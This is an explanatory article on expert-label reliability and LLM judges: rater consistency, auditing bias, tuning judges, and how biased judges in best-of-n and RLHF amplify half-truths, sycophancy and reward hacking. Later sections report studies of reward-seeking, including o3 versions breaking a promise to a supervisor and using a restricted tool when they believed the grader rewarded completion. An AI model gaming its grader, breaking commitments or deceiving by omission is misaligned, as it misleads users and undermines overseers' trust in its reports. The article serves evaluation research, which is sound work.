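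Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped that test–retest checks would also explain why raters disagree. Raters who repeat their own labels but differ from one another may have different standards, while an item may be ambiguous if raters also contradict themselves. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but these categories did not explain the pattern of agreement. The researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks.

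Experts also contradict themselves on difficult material. Roger Christman, a senior archivist for the state of Virginia, had reviewed 401,960 emails from a former governor's administration to decide which to release as public records. More than two years later, Cormack and Grossman asked him to label 2,798 of them again without seeing his earlier decisions. He changed his decision on 901, or 32%. They had not drawn the sample evenly from the whole collection, so the 32% is not an estimate of his overall error rate. Christman then reviewed the 901 emails a third time, and his third decision became the reference label.

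A third look can correct slips but can't reveal a consistent bias. The cardiologist could approve the same technical answers every week. An unbiased expert who made random errors on 10% of yes-or-no items would repeat only 82% of their labels when judging the same items again, so a team that chose between the two on consistency alone would pick the cardiologist.

Written reasons can do more to expose a bias. Chrome for Developers asks experts to explain every label. If the cardiologist often wrote "technical but correct", the developer could recalculate the scores, counting all those answers as failures. Model X would fall from 90% to 60%, and Model Y from 75% to 70%. The developer would learn that the ranking depends on how the test treats technical language before deciding whether the cardiologist or the panel was right.

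Shuffling the models' answers and hiding which model wrote each one also helps. If the cardiologist labels all of Model X's answers first and becomes stricter over time, Model Y will score lower even if its answers are just as good.

### Adding a second expert

A second expert can find a bias without labelling everything. Chrome for Developers suggests that the second expert audit a small subset, and that the team stop and fix the rubric if the two experts disagree. The second expert should label the subset without seeing the first expert's answers, because people who review an existing label may simply accept it.

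Suppose a second expert shares the panel's standard and labels a random 40 answers from each chatbot. On average, the second expert would fail 12 of Model X's answers and 2 of Model Y's that the cardiologist had passed, and would pass none that the cardiologist had failed. If the two experts were equally strict and differed only through random slips, the chance of all 14 disagreements going in the same direction would be about 1 in 8,000. The direction of the disagreements and how they are split between the models are therefore more informative than a single kappa.

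The same 80 labels can correct the comparison. Subtracting the overturned shares, 30% for Model X and 5% for Model Y, turns the cardiologist's 15-point lead for Model X into a 10-point lead for Model Y. The 95% interval runs from a 26-point lead for Model Y to a 6-point lead for Model X. This assumes the cardiologist labelled enough answers to make the original scores nearly exact, and with fewer the interval would be wider. Forty answers per model are enough to show that Model X's lead is unreliable, but ruling out a tie would take about 100 per model.

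Who supplies the labels matters as much as how many there are. A second cardiologist might be just as comfortable with technical language, and the two would then agree almost perfectly. A nurse, a family doctor or a patient would be more likely to expose the problem.

Random samples are good for measuring errors but correct only the few items they contain. Cormack and Grossman describe a way to direct extra labels to the items most likely to need them. When the expert and the software disagree about a document, another assessor decides. This requires far fewer extra labels than having a second person label everything and a third settle each disagreement. If the first two people disagreed on 20% of 1,000 items, that process would take 1,200 extra labels. But software that has learned the expert's bias will not flag the items where that bias caused an error, so a team also needs a random sample.

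### Choosing between a judge and a non-expert

Sometimes an expert has time to label only part of a dataset, and the team has to decide whether an LLM judge or a less qualified person should label the rest. Calderon and colleagues adapted their alternative annotator test to this situation. For each item, the judge and the less qualified person each get a score of 1 if their label matches the expert's and 0 if it doesn't. The rest of the test is unchanged.

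For example, suppose an expert, a judge and a trained non-expert all label the same 100 items. On 15 items only the judge matches the expert, on 8 only the non-expert does, and on the other 77 they do equally well. The advantage probabilities are therefore 0.92 for the judge and 0.85 for the non-expert. With the suggested allowance of 0.15 for trained non-experts, the judge wins easily. Without an allowance, its lead is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.07).

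The test treats the expert's labels as correct, so anyone who shares the expert's bias scores higher. A non-expert who applied the panel's standard perfectly to Model X's answers would match the cardiologist on only 70% of them. A judge that copied the cardiologist's leniency would match on all of them and win, even though the non-expert's labels would be better for patients. The test is therefore useful for extending an expert's labels once the team has other reasons to trust them.

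### When one rater finishes the work

In a common compromise, two people label an initial sample and, if they agree well enough, one of them labels the rest. This saves money, and Dorner and Hardt recommend something similar. It works if the sample resembles the remaining material and the rater's standard doesn't change.

The first condition is easy to break when a team keeps adding new models to an evaluation. Suppose that before Model X exists, the cardiologist and a second expert who shares the panel's standard label a sample of Model Y's answers. They agree on 95% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.88, far above the 0.61 that Chrome for Developers requires. The second expert then leaves, and the cardiologist alone labels Model X's answers, many of them technical, and gives the model a score of 90%. The earlier kappa fairly describes the two experts' agreement on Model Y's answers, but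 it provides almost no information about whether they would agree on Model X's.

A team can guard against this by having a second person label a random sample of answers from each new model, and repeating the check whenever the rubric or the users change. With only 80 double-labelled answers, taking 40 from each model would have revealed the cardiologist's bias, while taking all 80 from Model Y would have made the cardiologist look reliable.

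## Tuning a judge or a model to one rater's labels

A rater's bias normally affects only the items they label. If a team tunes an LLM judge to those labels, the judge can apply the same bias to every reply it scores afterwards, including replies from models the rater never saw. If the team then trains a chatbot to score well with that judge, the bias can change how the chatbot behaves.

### How teams tune a judge

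Usually, an expert labels some items and the judge labels the same ones. The team then keeps changing the judge until its labels match the expert's more closely.

Some teams edit the judge's prompt by hand, and others leave this to a second language model. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) instructs such a model to analyse each "error sample", work out how the current prompt caused the error, and rewrite the prompt to fix it. Any mismatch with the reference labels counts as an error, so if the expert is wrong and the judge is right, the second model still rewrites the prompt to correct the judge.

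A team can also paste labelled examples into the prompt. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), a judge received examples from a set of 20 labelled samples. Its alignment with the human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86 on the other 10 samples, a very small test.

With more data, a team can train numerical inputs to the judge instead of rewording its prompt. A language model turns its input into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) placed 32 extra vectors in front of this sequence and trained only those, leaving the model unchanged, to make the judge more likely to produce the human score. They trained on 9,615 shop-chatbot replies, which three people had each rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation,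 and tested on another 1,941. For a small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, Krippendorff's alpha with the human toxicity scores rose from −0.75 to 0.74. Before tuning, the model had given nearly every reply a score at one end of the scale, so much of the gain may come from learning to use the scale at all.

Janusko and colleagues trained on the rounded average of the three raters' scores because they wanted to capture the rating policy rather than any individual's habits. Averaging reduces the effect of a habit that only one rater has, which isn't possible with a single expert's labels. A copied habit is also harder to find in trained vectors than in a prompt, because people can't read the vectors.

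### Why tuning copies a bias but not a slip

Suppose 65% of a chatbot's replies are honest, 20% are outright lies, and 15% are half-truths, in which every sentence is true but the reply misleads by leaving something out. A panel would flag both the lies and the half-truths as deceptive. An expert flags only the lies, except on a random 5% of all replies, where the expert accidentally gives the opposite of the intended label.

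A judge that follows the panel's standard would disagree with this expert on 370 of 2,000 replies. Of these, 285 are half-truths, and the other 85 are slips scattered among the lies and the honest replies. Anyone who reads the mismatches will soon notice the half-truths. Adding one line to the prompt, such as "Do not flag a reply if every statement in it is true", would remove all 285 of those mismatches. No added line would remove the 85 slips, because nothing in the replies predicts them.

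The new line also creates 15 mismatches, on half-truths that the expert flagged by accident. That leaves 100 mismatches in 2,000, so the judge's agreement with the expert rises from 81.5% to 95%, a large improvement by the team's measure.

A judge with trainable weights could also memorise the 100 slips in the tuning data. It would then match all 2,000 labels, but it could not predict the expert's slips on new replies, so its agreement there could not exceed 95% on average. A test on new items can therefore reveal memorised slips but not the copied bias, because the expert treats half-truths the same way in the new items.

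| | Agreement with new labels from the same expert | Agreement with a second rater who has the panel's standard and also slips on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that copies the expert's standard | 95% | 81.5% |
| Judge that follows the panel's standard | 81.5% | 95% |

### What held-out items can show

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tuned a judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, to score how faithfully a generated text reports the facts supplied to the model that wrote it. They labelled 540 texts themselves and repeatedly revised the judge's prompt to bring its scores closer to their own. They also labelled 108 texts that they did not use for tuning.

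DeepSeek's weighted kappa with the human labels was 0.555 on the tuning set and 0.350 on the held-out set, which suggests that the prompt revisions had fitted the tuning texts. Kimi K3 scored 0.712 and 0.711 with the same final prompt, and the researchers chose it as their main judge. Without the held-out set, they would have had less reason to distrust DeepSeek. But the same people labelled both sets. If they shared a habit, such as forgiving a certain kind of omission, both of Kimi's scores could partly reflect agreement with that habit.

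Kochelka and colleagues also found a bias in the judge that its stable kappa did not reveal. They were testing whether models report false statements less faithfully than true ones. The judge, Kimi, scored texts about true statements 0.35 points higher than the humans did, but texts about false statements only 0.16 points higher. That 0.19-point difference is almost four times the 0.049-point effect that the study measured with Kimi. They found the bias by comparing the judge's errors across types of input, which requires no new labels.

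Held-out items can also share a flaw with the tuning items that doesn't come from a rater. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined judges that try to find the step at which an AI agent playing a text game went wrong. The benchmark's creators had inserted an error into each of 311 runs, and in 310 of them the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at that step. Judges fine-tuned on these labels found the error in 99.7% to 100% of runs from tasks they had not trained on, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while the three untuned judges they tested this way lost at most 9. The fine-tuned judges had relied on where the reasoning stopped, which also identified the error in the original held-out runs.

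### Evidence that raters' habits are learnable

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three datasets in which paid workers had written the test questions or sentences, often with a few workers producing most of the material. The language model BERT answered more accurately when it also received the worker's ID number. On OpenBookQA, one of the three datasets, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. BERT could also often recognise the most productive workers from their writing alone.

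The researchers then tested BERT on questions by workers whose writing it had not trained on. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was up to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. To check whether the new workers had written harder questions, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a worker's questions into the training data. Accuracy on that worker's remaining questions rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, on OpenBookQA and on a second dataset, CommonsenseQA. This suggests the model had been unfamiliar with the worker's style. The change was marginal on the third dataset, MNLI, which had far more workers.

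These people wrote the items as well as the answers, so they had more ways to leave a trace than a rater who only chooses "yes" or "no". *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of a judge tuned to one rater. It uses two datasets in which the same four people had labelled every item and explained each choice. On the dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.31 to 0.41.

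Chen and colleagues first checked whether the raters had recognisable habits. A classifier given one label and its explanation, with the effect of the item's content reduced, picked the right rater 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it was given the average of 50 annotations by the same person, it was right 96% of the time. A habit may be hard to see in a single label but very regular over a whole dataset, and judges are tuned on whole datasets.

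They then trained a separate add-on to a language model for each rater, first on that rater's answers and then to prefer those answers to another rater's answers to the same items. The outputs resembled the target rater's more closely than those of a model given only examples or a written profile. Explanations reflect personal style as well as judgement, so the 96% overstates how recognisable a rater would be from labels alone. The researchers did not treat any of the four raters as biased, but their results show that models can learn stable differences between people, and a bias is one such difference.

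Tuning a judge on one rater's labels and scoring it against other raters on the same items would measure the risk more directly, but such experiments seem to be rare. Janusko and colleagues ran a looser test of their toxicity judges, which were trained on shop-chatbot replies, using 940 texts from ToxiGen, a dataset with its own raters. They report that what the judges had learned carried over. This is some evidence that the judges had learned more than the original raters' quirks, although a fall in agreement would have been hard to interpret because the texts changed along with the raters.

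### When the expert's criteria shift

Shreya Shankar and colleagues found in 2024 that people refine their criteria as they grade, whereas the example assumes that the expert has one fixed standard. The essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* recounts that some criteria depend on which outputs the person sees, so nobody could have written them all down in advance. Husain and Shankar describe this as "criteria drift".

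Drift in the expert's standard makes the results of tuning hard to interpret. Suppose the expert labels 2,000 replies and starts counting half-truths as deceptive halfway through. If the team tunes the judge on the first 1,000 and tests it on the rest, agreement falls from 95% to 81.5%. The team may blame overfitting, but the judge has correctly learned the expert's old standard. If the team shuffles the replies before splitting them, agreement is about 88% in both halves. This looks like ordinary noise, and no fixed rule for half-truths can raise the figure.

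A shift in the expert's criteria can be an improvement, as it would be here. The remedy is to have the expert label a pilot sample until the criteria stop changing, write the criteria down, and have the expert relabel the early items before anyone tunes a judge.

The judge can also influence the expert. Many tools show the expert the judge's verdict to correct, then give the corrections to the judge as examples. The New Hampshire essay cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues, in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. If that happens in a tuning loop, agreement rises because the expert is deferring to the judge. The expert should therefore label each item before seeing the judge's verdict.

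### When a judge beats a second expert

A tuned judge will often agree with its expert more than a second expert does. In the example, a second expert who follows the panel's standard and also makes random errors on 5% of replies would match the first expert 78.4% of the time. The judge that copied the first expert's bias matches 95% of the time, and the judge that follows the panel matches 81.5% of the time. Both judges exceed human agreement, the first because it copies the bias and the second because it makes no random errors.

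Comparing each judge with the second expert distinguishes the two judges. The copy's agreement falls to 81.5%, while the other judge's rises to 95%. Looking only at the replies on which the two experts disagree, about 43 out of 200, also helps. The copy would agree with the first expert on about 35 of these, and the judge that follows the panel would do so on about 8. If the experts had the same standard and differed only through slips, a judge with that standard would agree with each expert on about half of them.

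This check shows whose standard the judge shares, not whose standard is right. It also fails if the second expert has the same bias as the first. The two experts would then agree on 90.5% of replies and the judge would match each of them on 95%, the same figures as if neither expert were biased and the judge had only averaged out their slips.

*Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) reports such a result. Judges and experts checked which claims appeared in answers to scientific questions. Kappa was 0.59 between one judge, Claude Sonnet 5, and an expert, and 0.48 between two experts. The paper treats this as agreement with a noisy panel and does not conclude that the judge is better than the experts. By the square-root rule, a judge that made no errors could reach about 0.69 if the experts' errors were independent, so a judge could reach 0.59 without copying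 an expert's bias. The judge and the experts could still share a bias.

### Training a model against a biased judge

The consequences grow when a team uses the judge to choose replies or train the chatbot. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n replies to a prompt and the user receives the one the judge scores highest.

Suppose the expert slightly prefers half-truths to fully honest replies, because caveats make a reply harder to read, and a judge copies this preference perfectly. The judge ranks half-truths first, honest replies second and lies last, so the user receives a half-truth whenever at least one of the n replies is one, which has probability 1 − 0.85ⁿ. The user receives a lie only if all n replies are lies, which has probability 0.2ⁿ. The last column is for a different judge, which applies the panel's standard but reverses a random 5% of its verdicts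 and chooses at random among the replies it passes.

| Replies per prompt | Biased judge: deception rate by its own verdicts | Biased judge: deception rate by the panel's standard | Unbiased judge with random slips: deception rate by the panel's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 4% | 32% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 48% | 4% |
| 16 | under 0.1% | 93% | 3% |

A little selection with the biased judge helps because it removes lies faster than it adds half-truths. More selection fills the output with half-truths, while the judge's own figures keep improving. Random errors let some deceptive replies through but don't favour any particular kind, so selection never makes the output worse.

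The rate by the panel's standard increases because the expert prefers half-truths. If the judge passed half-truths and honest replies alike, the rate would fall to about 19% and stay there.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a team trains a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then trains the chatbot to earn high rewards without moving too far from its original behaviour. If r is the reward and β is the strength of the optimisation, then for each prompt:

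change in how often a behaviour occurs = covariance of the behaviour with e^(βr) / average of e^(βr)

Both the covariance and the average are over the original chatbot's replies. Under weak optimisation, the behaviour becomes more common if replies that show it earn a higher average reward than replies that don't. Under strong optimisation, a few replies with extremely high rewards can outweigh the average. Optimisation can't amplify a behaviour that the original chatbot never shows.

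Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. If raters favour agreeable replies, the reward model can learn the same preference, and training then makes the chatbot more sycophantic. In their experiments, this bias in the reward was common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising, but someone must first identify the bias.

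### Reward-model overoptimisation

Optimising against a reward model can go wrong even when the rater is unbiased, because the reward model only approximates the rater. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" models on those labels. As they optimised a chatbot against a proxy, the chatbot's gold score rose and then fell, while its proxy score kept rising.

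For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score followed the curve d × (α − βd). Here d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the outputs have moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this β is unrelated to the one in Shapira and colleagues' formula). The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value. Larger proxies and more labels made the decline less severe.

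Gao and colleagues also considered whether random noise could explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then:

expected true gain = proxy gain × variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of each apparent gain is real. The true gain never turns negative, so the fall must have come from something else or from noise that violates these assumptions.

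The gold model in this experiment was perfectly consistent, since it always preferred the reply with the higher gold score. The decline therefore came from flaws in the copies. A human expert's bias is a separate problem that this kind of test can't detect, because the expert would take the gold model's place. In the best-of-n example the judge copied the expert exactly, so fresh labels from that expert would show steady improvement even as deception rose to 93%.

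*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found it with graders that scored replies against written rubrics. In a medical test on material unlike the training data, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

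*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares judges that reason before scoring with judges that don't. Models trained against the non-reasoning judges showed severe reward hacking, in which their scores rose without a matching improvement in quality. Models trained against the reasoning judges also improved according to a separate gold judge. But the gold judge was a language model too, so the models could have exploited weaknesses it shares with the reasoning judges.

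*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that rewards rose on both training and held-out questions, but the same judge scored both sets. The researchers acknowledge that they have no independent measure of how well the judge agrees with people. Their result shows that the gains extend to new questions, but not whether another grader would find them.

### Models that follow the grader

In all these cases, training rewards a biased behaviour directly. A model might also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and producing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

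The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models false beliefs that put the two in conflict. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, saying that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents saying the reverse. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows how far the model follows the grader.

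*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish the task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

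The researchers checked the method on a model that others had deliberately trained to cheat on tests. When the conflict was over a harmless choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for this model and 33 for the unmodified one.

These results show that late in training a model's honesty can depend on what it believes the grader rewards. If a model like this came to believe that its grader tolerates half-truths, it might start using them without ever having been rewarded for one. A biased rater could then affect behaviour well beyond the items on which the bias appeared, though the experiment did not test this. The results are also not evidence about the bias of any human rater, because the graders in the documents were fictional automated ones and nobody tuned the models to a particular person's labels.

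### Held-out raters and other defences

Geva and colleagues recommend using different people to label the training set and the test set. For a judge, this means tuning on some raters' labels and testing on other raters' labels. In the half-truth example, agreement would drop from 95% with the original expert to 81.5% with a new rater. With 200 test items, the second figure would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so the drop would be easy to see.

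All the raters should label the same test items, or random samples from the same pool. Otherwise a new rater might get easier items, which could hide the drop in agreement. With three or more raters, the team can tune on the labels from all but one, test on the remaining rater's labels, and repeat this for each rater. If agreement is low for only one rater, that person may have an unusual standard. If it is low for every rater left out, the judge may be learning the personal habits of the raters it was tuned on.

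Testing with a second grader won't always expose a problem caused by tuning to the first. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) reports that prompts for answering legal questions, when tuned to a lenient LLM judge, also did well with a strict one, sometimes better than prompts tuned to the strict judge. Prompts tuned to the strict judge transferred less well, so the direction of a grader's bias can matter.

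A written standard gives the judge something to follow besides the expert's labels. When Janusko and colleagues replaced a short rubric with the full guidelines the human raters had used, alpha for toxicity rose from −0.40 to 0.76 for Qwen 3.5 9B, without any tuning. For bias and personalisation, the full guidelines helped some models and hurt others. The workflow in *Thomson* (2026) is meant to close most gaps in the guidelines before experts spend time on calibration, and the experts label independently before discussing anything. Written guidelines also let outsiders object to a rule such as "ignore omissions", which they couldn't do if it existed only in the expert's labels.

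Statistical models can help to locate a bias. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that people and a judge respond to the same underlying quality, and that the judge also responds to other features of a reply:

judge's underlying score = β × human underlying score + γ × features

The features might include length or tone. If γ for length is clearly above zero, the judge favours long replies more than people do, and the team can subtract the excess. Across six judges and two benchmarks, the corrected scores matched human ratings better. But the target is human preferences, so if the only human is an expert who overlooks half-truths, the correction will push the judge towards overlooking them too. A team could use the same kind of model to compare the expert with a panel, but it would find only differences in the features the team thought to include.

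A more direct test is to take an honest reply that mentions a serious drawback, delete the sentence about the drawback and see whether the judge's verdict changes. The judge that copied the expert would pass both versions. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges this way on scientific claims, with people deciding which edits should change the verdict. When the judges were set to ignore about 95% of harmless edits, they responded to only 32% of the edits that mattered. None of this requires a second person to label the whole dataset, but someone other than the expert has to decide which edits matter.

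### When one person's preference is the target

Sometimes a team wants to copy one person's standard. If an assistant drafts letters for one lawyer, that lawyer's taste is the right standard, not a panel's. In that case, the judge with 95% agreement in the numerical example would be the better one, and the judge that followed the panel would be wrong about 15% of the replies. When Chen, Hong and colleagues train a model to imitate one of their four raters, they likewise treat the other raters' answers as valid alternatives that don't fit the target.

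Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, offer a way to make such a choice explicit. They compared 21 LLM judges on 50,013 pairs of replies and found that judges often agreed about which reply was clearer or more detailed even when they chose different winners. The judges weighted these qualities differently. The method can estimate new weights from a set of reference labels to adapt a judge to a chosen standard. A team could estimate one set of weights from its expert's labels and another from a panel's, compare them, and decide which to use.

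A company that adopts its expert's taste as its product standard can make the same argument. The argument doesn't extend to public claims about deception, which rely on a standard other people share. Even for the product, the expert's random mistakes and shifts in criteria matter, because the judge should learn what the expert would decide on reflection.
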